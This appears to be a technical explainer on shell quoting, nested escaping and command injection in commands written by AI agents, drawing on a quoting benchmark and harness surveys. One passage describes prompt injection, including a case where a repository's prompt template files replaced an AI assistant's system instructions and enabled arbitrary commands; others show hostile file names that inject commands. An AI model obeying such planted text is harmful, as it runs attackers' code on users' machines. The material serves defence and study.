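# Command injection and remote code execution through shell commands written by AI agents

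## How an agent's text becomes a running command

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, the most general of which runs shell commands. A shell is a program, such as Bash, PowerShell or cmd.exe, that reads a line of text and starts other programs based on it. With a shell, an agent can search a directory, install software, run a test suite or log in to another machine. The model only writes the command. The software around it, which developers call the harness, takes the model's output, runs the command in it and returns the result to the model.

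Shells treat certain characters, called metacharacters, as syntax. They include quotation marks, the dollar sign, the backtick, the semicolon and the backslash. File names and commit messages can contain these characters too, and unless whoever writes the command marks them as plain text, the shell can run data as a command. Programmers made this mistake in web applications long before language models existed. Now a model writes the command, often after reading text written by strangers.

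### From the reply to a process

Suppose a user asks an agent to show a file called `notes.txt`. The model's reply can take two forms, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, a benchmark of Bash commands that language models write, call raw and native. In the raw form the entire reply is a shell program, here `cat notes.txt` (`cat` prints a file). In the native form the model fills in a structured tool call, typically in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

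```
{"command": "cat notes.txt"}
```

The harness decodes the tool call and extracts the command string. JSON requires a backslash before any double quote inside a string, but a correct decoder removes exactly the escaping that a correct encoder added. When Li and colleagues sent stored commands through such a round trip, the success rate did not change. JSON escaping does not protect the command once it reaches the shell, so a valid tool call can still contain a badly quoted command.

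GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, describes the next steps. Bash reads its input from a file, from a string that follows the option `-c`, or from a terminal. It splits the input into words and operators (such as `;` and `|`), groups them into commands, and replaces variables, wildcards and the like with their values, a step called expansion, before it starts a program. `cat notes.txt` contains nothing to expand, so Bash finds `cat` and has the operating system start it with a list of two items, `cat` and `notes.txt`, called the argument vector, or argv. The new process does not receive the line that the model wrote. When the process ends, it returns an exit status, a number that is zero by convention if it succeeded, and the harness sends the output, usually with the status, to the model.

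### Quoting, and a file named $(date).txt

The expansions follow a fixed order, which GNU's *Shell Expansions* lists:

1. Brace expansion turns `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt b.txt`.
2. Going from left to right, Bash fills in home directories (`~`), variables, arithmetic and command substitutions. A command substitution is a command inside `$(...)` or backticks; Bash runs it and puts its output in its place.
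3. Word splitting cuts the results apart, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines.
4. Filename expansion replaces a wildcard such as `*.txt` by the names that match it.
5. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks and backslashes that the writer put there.

Now take a file whose name is `$(date).txt`, which Linux permits. The program `date` prints the current time, and to Bash the name looks like a request to run it. An agent that wants to read the file might write the name in any of these ways:

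| Command | Does `date` run? | What `cat` receives |
|---|---|---|
| `cat $(date).txt` | yes | six arguments: `Wed`, `Oct`, `7`, `10:15:00`, `UTC`, `2026.txt` |
| `cat "$(date).txt"` | yes | one argument: `Wed Oct  7 10:15:00 UTC 2026.txt` |
| `cat '$(date).txt'` | no | one argument: `$(date).txt` |

Without quotes, Bash runs `date`, inserts the output into the line and splits it at the spaces, so `cat` looks for six files that do not exist. Double quotes prevent the splitting but not the substitution. GNU's *Double Quotes* explains that the dollar sign and the backtick keep their special meaning inside double quotes, and that the backslash keeps some of its special meaning. Single quotes disable all of this, so `cat` gets the actual filename.

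The double-quoted version is deceptively dangerous. It handles spaces (as in `my notes.txt`), apostrophes and wildcards, so a writer who always uses double quotes will be right nearly every time. The habit fails only when the text contains a dollar sign, a backtick, a double quote or an awkwardly placed backslash.

Escaping does the same job one character at a time. It marks a metacharacter, usually with a backslash in Bash, so that the shell treats it as plain text. For example, `cat "\$(date).txt"` also opens the file. Greg's Wiki, an online reference on Bash, points out that a backslash has no effect inside single quotes. To include an apostrophe in single-quoted text, the writer therefore has to close the quotes, add an escaped apostrophe and open them again, so *it's* becomes `'it'\''s'`.

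The order of expansion also determines when a filename containing shell syntax is dangerous. If the agent writes `cat *.txt` in a directory that contains a file named `$(date).txt`, Bash does not run `date`, because it expands filenames after it has finished with command substitutions. Similarly, a semicolon inside a variable's value does not separate commands, because Bash looks for operators before it expands variables. The danger comes from text that is already in the line when a shell starts to read it. If the expanded string is passed to a second shell, that shell parses it again from the start, so nested commands need repeated escaping.

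The term "escape sequence" has two meanings. In a command, it is a backslash and the characters after it, such as `\n` for a newline, which Bash decodes inside the special quotes `$'...'`. On a terminal, it is a series of characters, often starting with the escape character, that the terminal interprets as an instruction instead of displaying; "control sequence" is the clearer name for this. The command `echo $'\x1b[1mdate\x1b[0m'` uses both kinds to print the word *date* in bold. Bash decodes each `\x1b` into a single escape character, and the terminal then applies the control sequence that starts with that character.

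### Code and data in one string

MITRE, an American non-profit, lists command injection as *CWE-78* in its catalogue of software weaknesses. A program has this weakness if it builds an operating-system command from outside input without neutralising characters that could alter the command. In MITRE's example, a program passes a user's text to `nslookup`, a tool for looking up internet addresses. A user who enters `example.org; date` gets the lookup and then the date, because the semicolon separates the two commands.

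The same entry describes a different mistake, in which a program lets outside input choose the entire command. An agent's shell tool does this by design, because the model is supposed to pick both the program and its arguments. A developer cannot remove that choice without losing most of the tool's usefulness. MITRE also lists a product that let remote users run commands by creating a file with metacharacters in its path, which is the `$(date).txt` case with an attacker choosing the embedded command.

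Injection is possible because a shell string holds code and data in one sequence of characters, with only punctuation to tell them apart. An argument vector separates them by position. Python's standard function for starting programs accepts either:

```
subprocess.run("cat " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["cat", name])
```

When `name` is `$(date).txt`, the first line passes the unquoted command from the table above to a shell, which runs `date`. The second line starts `cat` directly with a list of two items. No shell parses the name, so it needs no quotes and its dollar sign has no special meaning. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for unsafe versions of this pattern in the code of agent tools. It traces a tool's parameters through the code and warns if they reach a call such as `subprocess.run`. A finding inside a tool function starts with a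 confidence score of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function, because the tool function may be processing text that a model generated.

A program that receives an argument vector still has to decide which items are options, and it usually identifies them by a leading dash. Argument injection occurs when the program treats text meant as data as an option. MITRE's *CWE-88* illustrates this with a script that runs `ls -l` on a file name and accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. That rule excludes every shell metacharacter, but the "file name" `-aR` passes and makes `ls` list the whole directory tree. One remedy is to write `ls -l --` before the name, since `--` marks the end of the options. MITRE also cites a Python dependency manager that avoided command injection in its Git commands but let attackers add options, potentially allowing them to execute code.

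Prompt injection targets the model instead of the shell. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. MITRE's *CWE-1427* classes the underlying weakness as a child of command injection. Like a shell command built from outside input, a prompt combines trusted instructions and outside text in one string. A shell has published rules, so correct quoting determines what it treats as data, but language models have no equally reliable way to mark text as data. MITRE notes that a model often cannot tell which of its instructions are malicious. MITRE also warns that sending the model's output to a code interpreter can lead to remote code execution. This term covers any attack in which someone elsewhere gets code of their choice to run on the victim's machine, whichever flaw they used.

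### How six harnesses hand over a command

How much of this applies to a given agent depends on its harness. Li and colleagues read the source code of six public systems, each at a fixed version, and recorded what each one requires from the model and what it does with the reply. Codex, SWE-agent and OpenHands are coding agents, LangChain and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents, and Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks.

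| System | Form of the reply | What the harness does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | native | gives the string to a shell with `-c` or `-lc` |
| SWE-agent | raw | enters it in a Bash session that stays open |
| LangChain | native | writes it to a shell's standard input |
| Terminal-Bench | raw | sends it to an interactive shell through tmux, a terminal manager |
| OpenHands | native | splits it into an argument vector and starts the program without a shell |
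| AutoGen | native | writes generated code to a temporary file and runs the file through an argument vector |

The same reply can therefore have different effects. If the model forgets a closing quotation mark, Bash running under `-c` reaches the end of the string, reports a syntax error and exits. In a session that stays open, Bash waits for the missing mark and, unless the harness catches the error, may read the agent's next command as more of the unfinished text. An exclamation mark can recall earlier commands from the shell's history, even inside double quotes, but Bash enables this feature by default only in interactive shells. A double-quoted message containing `!date` could thus come out differently in Terminal-Bench's interactive shell and in Codex's `-c` string.

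The OpenHands route removes the shell's hazards, but also its conveniences, such as pipes. If an agent tried to run `date | cat` this way, `date` would receive `|` and `cat` as arguments and reject them. With AutoGen's temporary file, the harness doesn't have to quote the program as a whole, but if the file is a shell script, quotes inside it matter as much as before.

Each row of the survey is based on one or two source files, so it documents a path that exists in the system but may miss others. The harness also does not always start the last shell that interprets the model's text. A model can write a command that opens another shell, for example by logging in to a remote machine. Even a harness that starts programs from an argument vector will run a shell if the model names one as the program.

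### A model's error and an attacker's text

Harm can begin with nobody attacking. One task in the benchmark by Li and colleagues asks for a file whose text includes the word *date* between backticks. The obvious way to write that part of the text is

```
echo "back\slash and `date` here" > out.txt
```

Bash keeps the backslash because the letter after it has no special meaning. But it runs the text inside the backticks as a command, so the file contains the current time instead of the word `date`. The command still exits with status zero because Bash encountered no error.

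Li and colleagues ran commands from six models under four combinations of reply form and operating environment, with 4,368 executions in each combination. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failures were silent, meaning the command exited with status zero but left the wrong result. These made up 41 to 62 executions per combination, or about one in a hundred, on tasks that mostly contain deliberately awkward text. An agent that relies on the exit status would continue after each of them as if the command had succeeded.

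The same quoting mistake becomes a vulnerability when an outsider chooses the text. An attacker can add a file to a public code repository with a command substitution in its name. If an agent includes that name in a shell command without proper quoting, the shell runs the attacker's command, even though the model has followed no hidden instruction.

Prompt injection can work even when the command is correctly quoted, because the attacker writes instructions into a file and the model follows them when it produces the command. Correct escaping would have stopped the malicious file name but doesn't prevent this attack. An entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public listing of software flaws, describes such a case in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. In versions before 1.71.0, a malicious repository could include prompt template files that replaced the AI assistant's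 system instructions as soon as a user opened the workspace. Combined with other editor features, this let an attacker run arbitrary commands through task definitions. The entry records no known exploitation and rates the technical impact as total.

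## How escaping multiplies when commands are nested

In `cat '$(date).txt'`, one pair of single quotes is enough because only one shell reads the name. Agents also write commands that several interpreters read in turn. For example, to check something on a server, an agent may write a command for its own shell that contains a command for the server's shell, which may itself contain a short Python program. A parser boundary is a point where a string passes to another interpreter, which applies its own quoting rules.

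### Boundaries that a command can cross

| Where the text passes on | What parses it next |
|---|---|
| a JSON tool call | the harness's JSON decoder |
| the harness's own `bash -c` | Bash on the agent's machine |
| `bash -c "..."` within the command | a second Bash on the same machine |
| `ssh host "..."` | the login shell of an account on another machine |
| `docker exec box sh -c "..."` | a shell inside a container |
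| a `run:` step of a CI service, which builds and tests code automatically | a decoder for the configuration file, then a shell |
| `sed`, `python3 -c` or a database client | that program's own language: patterns, Python or SQL |

Some wrappers add no parser. `docker exec box cat notes.txt` starts `cat` in the container from a list of arguments, and no shell runs unless the command names one. `ssh`, which runs commands on a remote machine, always involves a shell. According to OpenBSD's *ssh* manual page, it joins its arguments with spaces and sends the result to the server as a command line. The server then passes that line to the user's login shell with `-c`, according to OpenBSD's *sshd* manual page. That shell may not be Bash.

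Joining the arguments removes the grouping that the local quotes created. In an example from the manual page for Debian's *shell-quote*, a quoting tool, `ssh host touch 'hi there'` creates two files, `hi` and `there`, because `ssh` doesn't send the quotes to the remote machine. Glaser (2023), in *command [argument ...] in ssh(1)*, a post to the OpenSSH developers' mailing list, points out that the receiving shell cannot distinguish a space typed inside an argument from one that `ssh` added between arguments.

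A remote login therefore behaves much like a nested `bash -c`. Li and colleagues ran the same stored commands both ways, and the success rates were identical for seven of eight model configurations and differed by one task for the eighth.

Each interpreter that reads a nested command removes one layer of escaping, so the writer has to add the layers in reverse order, starting with the rules of the innermost program and ending with those of the first interpreter. In an SQL query inside a single-quoted Bash string, the apostrophe in *it's* first becomes two apostrophes, as SQL requires. Each of those then becomes `'\''` for Bash, for a total of eight characters.

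In symbols, let D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ be what the interpreters do to the text, in the order in which they read it. For each one the writer needs an escaping E that it exactly undoes, so that Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)) = x for any text x. The string to write for a text t is then

```
E₁(E₂(...Eₙ(t)...))
```

If commands are escaped correctly at every boundary, the number of boundaries does not affect the result. When Li and colleagues passed stored commands through an extra parser without escaping them, the success rate fell by at least 55 percentage points. It did not fall when they escaped the same commands first.

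### The growth formulas

Suppose the text contains a double quote and every layer uses double quotes. The first layer puts one backslash before the quote, giving `\"`. The second layer has to escape both of those characters, which gives `\\\"`. Each layer doubles the existing backslashes and adds one for the quote, so b backslashes become 2b + 1. Starting from zero, this produces 1, 3, 7 and 15, or 2ⁿ − 1 after n layers. The dollar sign and the backtick follow the same formula. A literal backslash doubles at every layer, becoming 2ⁿ backslashes after n layers.

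Escaping grows faster with single quotes. The splice `'\''`, which stands for one apostrophe in single-quoted text, contains three apostrophes and a backslash. The next layer replaces each of those apostrophes with the same splice and leaves the backslash alone. After n layers, the original apostrophe has become 3ⁿ apostrophes and 1 + 3 + … + 3ⁿ⁻¹ = (3ⁿ − 1)/2 backslashes, for a total of (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2 characters.

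| Layers | Backslashes before a literal `"` | Backslashes for a literal `\` | Characters for a literal apostrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 40 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 121 |

At two layers the apostrophe in *it's* is already `'\''\'\'''\''`.

These counts assume that every layer uses the same kind of quote. Alternating between single and double quotes requires far fewer backslashes. For example, `ssh host 'echo "Hello"'` needs none. But Bash has only two ordinary kinds of quotation mark, so alternating no longer works by the third layer, or sooner if the text itself contains a quote.

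The figure for backslashes is the number that always works, but fewer are often enough. Under GNU's rule, Bash removes a backslash inside double quotes only before a dollar sign, a backtick, a double quote, another backslash or a newline. A single backslash before the letter `d` therefore passes through any number of double-quoted layers unchanged, but the first layer removes one before a dollar sign. Someone who works out the rule by trial could conclude that backslashes don't need doubling. The rule is also hard to write down correctly. *Special meaning of &lt;backslash&gt; inside double quotes*, Clare's defect report on the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, showed that the official wording was wrong for a backslash followed by a backslash, and the standard's maintainers accepted the report.

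### Sending $(date) through two shells

Suppose an agent has to make a server print the words `Run $(date) daily`, perhaps as part of some instructions for an administrator. With double quotes at both layers and Bash at both ends, the command is

```
ssh host "echo \"Run \\\$(date) daily\""
```

If the model sends it in a JSON tool call, the text goes through these stages:

| Reader | What it receives |
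|---|---|
| JSON decoder | `ssh host \"echo \\\"Run \\\\\\$(date) daily\\\"\"` |
| local Bash | `ssh host "echo \"Run \\\$(date) daily\""` |
| `ssh`, as its last argument | `echo "Run \$(date) daily"` |
| remote Bash, after `-c` | `echo "Run \$(date) daily"` |
| `echo` | `Run $(date) daily` |

The JSON version has six backslashes before the dollar sign instead of seven, because JSON requires backslashes and double quotes to be escaped but not dollar signs. After JSON decoding, the local Bash reads three backslashes. It turns the first two into one backslash, and the third, with the dollar sign, into a plain dollar sign. The remote Bash receives `\$` and removes the remaining backslash.

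In the next examples, only the number of backslashes before the dollar sign changes in the line that the local Bash reads. TIME stands for the output of `date`, such as `Wed Oct  7 10:15:00 UTC 2026`.

| Backslashes | Text inside the quotes at the remote Bash | Where `date` runs | What `echo` prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `Run TIME daily` | local machine | `Run TIME daily` |
| 1 | `Run $(date) daily` | server | `Run TIME daily` |
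| 2 | `Run \TIME daily` | local machine | `Run \TIME daily` |
| 3 | `Run \$(date) daily` | nowhere | `Run $(date) daily` |
| 4 | `Run \\TIME daily` | local machine | `Run \TIME daily` |
| 5 | `Run \\$(date) daily` | server | `Run \TIME daily` |
| 6 | `Run \\\TIME daily` | local machine | `Run \\TIME daily` |
| 7 | `Run \\\$(date) daily` | nowhere | `Run \$(date) daily` |

A writer who forgets one of the two layers uses one backslash, and the server runs `date`. With no backslash, the agent's own machine runs it. If the two clocks agree, the output is the same either way, so the agent can't tell which machine ran the command. That hardly matters for `date`, but it would matter for a command that changes files.

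Seven backslashes are right for three layers. With only two layers here, they leave one stray backslash in the output, but `date` doesn't run. If the writer also escapes the inner quotation marks for an extra layer, the remote Bash treats them as literal characters, reaches an unquoted parenthesis and stops with a syntax error.

Adding backslashes until the output looks right is risky because a wrong number executes the text. For n double-quoted layers, the dollar sign stays literal only if the number of backslashes is 2ⁿ − 1 plus a multiple of 2ⁿ. With two layers that means 3, 7, 11 and so on, so five backslashes execute the text just as one does. An agent that starts with none and adds one after each failure runs the command on its own machine, then on the server, then on its own machine again, before it reaches three.

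### A second shell never sees the first shell's quotes

Single quotes switch off every expansion in Bash, but only in the shell that removes them, so they don't avoid all this counting. In `ssh host echo '$(date)'`, the local Bash leaves the text alone, removes the quotes and starts `ssh`, which sends `echo $(date)` to the server. The remote Bash then runs `date`. The same happens to other metacharacters. *Unix/Linux Shell Quoting for remote shells*, a set of course notes, gives the example `ssh localhost echo "Here today ; gone tomorrow."`, which prints *Here today* and then a Bash error saying that the command `gone` was not found.

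Quotes protect text from the server's shell only if they are still in the string when it arrives, as in `ssh host "echo '\$(date)'"`. The local Bash treats the apostrophes inside the double quotes as ordinary characters and passes them on. They therefore don't protect the dollar sign from the local Bash, so the dollar sign needs a backslash.

Programs often apply this pattern to a value that they don't know in advance:

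```
ssh host "cat '$name'"
```

The local Bash inserts the value of `name` and does not scan it again for substitutions. If the name is `$(date).txt`, the server receives `cat '$(date).txt'` and looks for the right file. If the name is `it's.txt`, the server receives `cat 'it's.txt'`, in which the second apostrophe closes the quote and the third opens another that never closes. If the name is `a'$(date)'b`, the server receives `cat 'a'$(date)'b'`. The apostrophes in the name leave `$(date)` outside the quotes, so the server runs `date`.

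The value inside the template's single quotes can itself contain single quotes, so the template adds a layer of escaping only if something also rewrites the ones in the value. Greg's Wiki warns that forwarding arbitrary arguments to a remote machine is much harder than it looks, and its solution uses Bash's `printf %q` to requote each argument before `ssh` joins them.

### Heredocs

A heredoc, short for here-document, supplies a program's input from the lines that follow the command, up to a delimiter that the writer chooses. Agents often use one to create a file:

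```
cat > note.txt <<'END'
Run "$(date)" daily, it's quick.
END
```

Bash copies the middle line into the file unchanged. Under GNU's rules, quoting any part of the delimiter turns off expansion for the whole text. Without those quotes, Bash expands variables and runs command substitutions, so the writer has to put a backslash before each dollar sign or backtick that should stay literal. GNU's *Here-Documents* adds that a backslash needs doubling only before a dollar sign, backtick, newline or another backslash.

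Quotation marks have no special meaning in the body of a heredoc. If the delimiter is unquoted, `'$(date)'` therefore runs `date` and puts its output between two single quotes. A double quote escaped out of habit also keeps its backslash, which Bash would remove inside a double-quoted string.

Over `ssh`, a heredoc can save a layer:

```
ssh host sh <<'END'
echo 'Run $(date) daily'
END
```

The server's login shell parses only the word `sh`. The local Bash sends the middle line unchanged as input, and the new shell on the server parses it once, so it needs no backslashes. If the delimiter is unquoted, the local Bash runs `date` before sending anything, despite the apostrophes. According to Greg's Wiki, this method prevents the remote command from using its standard input for anything else.

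A quoted delimiter prevents expansion only in the shell that parses the heredoc. If the whole command is wrapped in `bash -c "..."`, the outer Bash parses it as a double-quoted string and runs a `$(date)` in the heredoc body before the inner Bash starts.

The delimiter can also turn up in the text. Suppose an agent saves a short tutorial about heredocs:

```
cat > tutorial.txt <<'END'
Finish the text with this line:
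END
date
END
```

Bash writes one line to the file and then runs `date`. It then tries to run the last `END` as a command and reports that no such command exists, but `date` has already run. Quoting the delimiter doesn't prevent this, because Bash still looks for the closing line. *Here Documents*, a chapter of a Bash scripting guide, recommends a delimiter unusual enough not to occur in the content. This helps prevent accidents, but someone who can predict the delimiter can put it in the content on purpose.

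The opposite failure occurs when Bash never finds the heredoc's closing delimiter, which must be alone on its line, without even a trailing space. The code editor Zed wrapped each command from its agent in parentheses, so a correct command that ended in the delimiter `EOF` now ended in `EOF)`, and the shell reported an unexpected end of file. Chen and Konka fixed this in *terminal*, a change to Zed's code that inserts a newline before the closing parenthesis.

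### Bash, PowerShell and cmd.exe

Each shell has its own escape character, so a layer that is correct for one can be wrong for another.

| | Bash | PowerShell | cmd.exe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape character | backslash | backtick | caret, `^` |
| Quotes that keep all text literal | `'...'` | `'...'` | none |
| An apostrophe inside those quotes | `'\''` | `''` | does not apply |
| `$(date)` inside double quotes | runs `date` | runs `date` | plain text |

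Microsoft's *about_Quoting_Rules* gives PowerShell's rules for escaping quotes. An apostrophe in a single-quoted string is written as two, so it becomes 2, 4 and then 8 characters over three layers of nesting, which is slower growth than with Bash's splice. A double quote in a double-quoted string can be escaped with backticks, and it needs 1, 3 and then 7 of them, the same growth as backslashes in Bash.

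Text escaped for Bash is not safe in PowerShell, where a backslash has no special meaning. PowerShell runs the command in `"\$(date)"` and prints a backslash followed by the date and time. Escaping for PowerShell can also cause Bash to run commands, because PowerShell's escape character, the backtick, starts a command substitution in Bash. If a PowerShell string with two backtick-escaped dollar signs reaches Bash in double quotes, Bash tries to run the text between the backticks.

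PowerShell also accepts curly quotation marks as string delimiters. The typographic apostrophe in *it’s* is an ordinary character in Bash, but in PowerShell it ends a single-quoted string. An escaping function that handles only the straight apostrophe will miss the curly one, which is common in text copied from web pages and word processors.

For `cmd.exe`, the older Windows shell, Microsoft's *Command shell overview* requires a caret before characters such as `&` and `|` in an argument, or quotation marks around them. Even inside double quotes, `cmd.exe` still replaces a variable written as `%NAME%`. It also ignores a backslash before a quotation mark, so `\"`, which Bash and JSON treat as a literal quote, can end the quoted part and expose the rest of the text. In his notes on batch files, van der Woude observes that nested commands may need an escape for the escape character too, which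 causes the same doubling.

The rule that a boundary removes one layer doesn't always hold in `cmd.exe`. When another program passes it a command string, `cmd.exe` keeps the outer quotation marks only if the string meets several conditions listed by Microsoft. These include having exactly one pair of quotation marks, naming an executable file, and having no characters such as `&` or parentheses between the quotes. Otherwise `cmd.exe` strips the outer quotation marks. So a quoted program path under `C:\Program Files` can keep its quotes, while one under `C:\Program Files (x86)` loses them and breaks at the first space.

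A single command line from an agent on Windows can pass through several shells with no escape character in common, for example if the agent uses PowerShell to start `cmd.exe`, which then runs `ssh` to a Linux server.

### From an escaping error to an injection path

An escaping error allows command injection when an outsider can supply text that one of the nested interpreters parses as syntax, and that syntax makes the interpreter run a command the outsider chose. Both conditions are necessary. If every interpreter reads the text as data, the escaping has worked. If the text can only cause a syntax error or a stray backslash, the outsider can break the existing command but can't add a new one.

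An escaping mistake in any one layer is enough to let an outsider inject a command, even if the writer escaped the text correctly for the others. The layer containing the mistake also determines where the command runs and with whose permissions. If the mistake is in the layer meant for the server, the command runs on the server under the agent's account there. If it is in the local layer, the command runs on the machine where the agent works.

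The condition covers every text that the outsider could supply, including those nobody has thought to try. The command `ssh host "cat '$name'"` handles names with spaces, semicolons, wildcards and dollar signs, so it can work for years before a file name with an apostrophe breaks it. The apostrophe closes the single quotes early, and the remote shell parses the text after it as shell syntax.

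## How often models get nested quoting wrong

Most tests of AI agents can't show how well a model quotes its commands. An agent that fails a long task may have misunderstood the request, picked the wrong tool or mangled a file name, and an agent that succeeds may have needed four attempts to get the quoting right. Li and colleagues designed QuoteBench to test quoting alone. The model gets one attempt at a small task, and a program then checks what its command leaves behind.

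### What the tasks ask for

Li and colleagues studied commands that had already gone wrong, including 86 incidents from their own sessions with coding agents, 50 with Codex and 36 with Claude. They also screened 412 public reports, read 34 in full and kept 17 in which a model had written a faulty Bash command. In five of those 17, the command had to pass through a second parser, such as a shell on a remote machine.

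The incidents led to 14 families of tasks:

| Source of trouble | Task families |
|---|---|
| Quotes and expansion in literal text | writing a file, writing JSON, Git commits, environment variables, heredocs |
| Word splitting and file names | passing arguments, hostile file names, finding files by pattern, bulk renaming |
| A second small language inside the command | counting matches with `grep`, replacing text with `sed`, looking up a field |
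| A second shell | two local simulations of commands sent over `ssh` |

Each family has four tasks, for a total of 56. One task in each family is a control with harmless text. The other three repeat the operation with text that contains characters such as quotation marks, dollar signs, line breaks or leading dashes.

One of the file-writing tasks asks for a file `out.txt` with exactly this text and a single newline at the end:

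```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

This is the task behind the earlier `echo` example, in which Bash ran `date`. Double quotes around the full text also make Bash run `pwd` (which prints the current directory) and end the string at the quotation mark before `double`. A command that works is

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
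```

Here `printf` prints the text followed by a newline, and the `'\''` splice takes care of the two apostrophes.

The checker compares the file byte for byte and looks for stray files, so any command that produces the right result passes. In other families it checks the argument vector a program received, the parsed JSON, the directory or the Git history. To test the checkers, Li and colleagues damaged correct results in 197 ways, for example by deleting a file or changing one byte. The checkers rejected all 197 and accepted every reference solution.

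### The same reply through one more shell

For the main experiment, eight models at fixed settings each wrote one command per task on July 31, 2026. The prompt told them that their reply would go straight to `bash -c`. Li and colleagues ran each stored reply that way and then ran it again inside another command, pasted between double quotes without any escaping:

```
bash -c "REPLY"
```

Nobody asks the model for a new reply, so the added shell accounts for any difference between the two results.

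The correct `printf` command above doesn't survive this. The inner Bash receives

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and TIME here
'\''single'\'' double /work 100%' > out.txt
```

where TIME is the output of `date` and `/work` is the current directory. Inside the outer double quotes, the apostrophes protected neither substitution. The first shell also took the quotation marks around `double` as the end of one quoted part and the start of another, and removed both. What remains is a valid command that writes the wrong text and exits with status zero.

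The table gives the results out of 56 tasks. The models come from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Opus), Google (Gemini) and Alibaba (Qwen).

| Model | Solved directly | Solved through the added shell | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 (100.0%) | 16 (28.6%) | 71.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 55 (98.2%) | 14 (25.0%) | 73.2 |
| Opus-5 | 54 (96.4%) | 17 (30.4%) | 66.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 54 (96.4%) | 16 (28.6%) | 67.9 |
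| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 (94.6%) | 17 (30.4%) | 64.3 |
| Opus-4.8 | 51 (91.1%) | 15 (26.8%) | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 (85.7%) | 17 (30.4%) | 55.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 44 (78.6%) | 11 (19.6%) | 58.9 |

Of 415 commands that worked directly, 123 still worked through the added shell. The 33 that had failed directly failed again.

Being good at quoting for one shell barely helped models when a second was added. GPT-5.5 solved every task directly, eight more than Qwen3.5-27B, but with the extra shell, one fewer of its solutions still worked than Qwen's. More reasoning didn't help either. Li and colleagues took six models with adjustable reasoning and replayed their replies from each setting through the added shell. Between 23.2% and 33.9% of the tasks passed, and no model's pass rate varied by more than 5.4 percentage points between settings.

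The replay measures how many correct commands break when something downstream adds a shell without escaping the command. The losses are not a fair measure of the models' error rate, because the models wrote for the route that the prompt described and the experimenters then changed it. When the prompt mentioned the extra shell, the eight models solved between 14.3% and 91.1% of the tasks, and six of them recovered a large part of the loss.

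Awkward text isn't the only thing that breaks. On the 14 control tasks alone, the models lost 28.6 to 57.1 points, which is four to eight tasks each. Models use double quotes and dollar signs in perfectly ordinary commands, as in these two:

```
cat "my notes.txt"
awk '{print $1}' notes.txt
```

In the first command, the added shell treats the mark before `my` as a closing quote and splits the line at the next space, so the inner Bash only runs `cat my`. The second command should print the first word of each line, but the added shell replaces `$1` with its own first argument, which is normally empty, so `awk` prints each line in full without reporting an error. The output would still be correct for a file with one word per line.

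The loss remains for all eight models when any one family of tasks is left out, so no single family causes it. Models with similar total scores failed on different families, so a total score is a poor predictor of which kind of command a model will get wrong.

Li and colleagues also collected two more replies per task from every model, and each model's loss varied by only 1.8 to 7.1 points across the three rounds. To check that the failures weren't specific to the published examples, they wrote another 42 hazardous tasks and kept them private. GPT-5.6-sol and Opus-4.8 each solved 92.9% of these directly, but their scores fell by 73.8 and 76.2 points, respectively, when the commands passed through the added shell.

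### A real ssh connection and a careless JSON encoder

Putting a finished command between double quotes after `ssh host` is the same mistake as writing an unescaped `bash -c "..."`, so the mistake is less contrived than it may look. In the `ssh` replay by Li and colleagues, losses were 55.4 to 71.4 points, and the results almost exactly matched those for `bash -c`. The connection ran from a container to itself, so the replay didn't test network faults or logins, but those aren't quoting problems.

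The same thing can happen without a second shell. A correct JSON encoder does not damage a command, as the round trip through a tool call showed. But when Li and colleagues pasted replies from six of the models into a JSON string without encoding them, the models' scores fell by between 51.8 and 66.1 points, and GPT-5.5 dropped from 56 solved tasks to 19.

JSON and double-quoted Bash strings both give special meaning to the double quote and the backslash, so many of the commands that break in one also break in the other. Often the pasted reply was not valid JSON. This failure is safer because the decoder rejects the call before anything runs. A reply can also be valid JSON but change the command's meaning. In `grep '\bdate\b' notes.txt`, the `\b` marks the edge of a word, so `grep` finds *date* but not *update*. A JSON decoder reads `\b` as a backspace character. If the command is pasted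 without escaping the backslashes, `grep` searches for *date* between two backspaces and finds nothing, and an agent could easily conclude that the word isn't in the file.

### What exit codes and ShellCheck miss

The share of failures that were silent, given earlier as between 23.4% and 47.0%, depends heavily on the command-line tools. Both ends of that range come from the same native replies. With macOS tools, 132 of them failed, 62 silently. With the GNU tools common on Linux, 222 failed, 52 silently. The silent share was lower with the GNU tools mainly because failures with an error rose from 70 to 170.

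These commands ran directly, without the added shell, so the percentages don't measure how many of the nested failures were silent. The `printf` and `awk` examples show that some nested failures can be silent.

A linter checks code for likely mistakes without running it. ShellCheck, the best-known linter for shell scripts, warns about unquoted variables and similar slips. When Li and colleagues ran it on the replies, it flagged 34.6% of those that worked directly but failed through the added shell, compared with 11.4% of those that worked both ways. A warning is therefore some evidence that a command will fail through the added shell, but ShellCheck passed nearly two thirds of the commands that did. It could not have done much better, because it checked only the reply itself, and most of these replies were correct Bash that failed only when another program pasted them into a longer line.

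ShellCheck also flags many scripts that work. *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 952 requests for Bash code, called BashBench. The study recorded whether each script passed a functional test and whether it was clean, meaning it parsed and had no ShellCheck findings of any severity. On the 179 multi-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 91.1% of the functional tests, but only 58.7% of its scripts were clean. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.4% and 63.1%.

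Some of the findings concern style, and others point to faults that appear only with unusual input. For example, a script by DeepSeek-V3.2 read lines with `read` but omitted the `-r` option, without which Bash drops backslashes from the input. The script still passed its test, which contained no backslashes.

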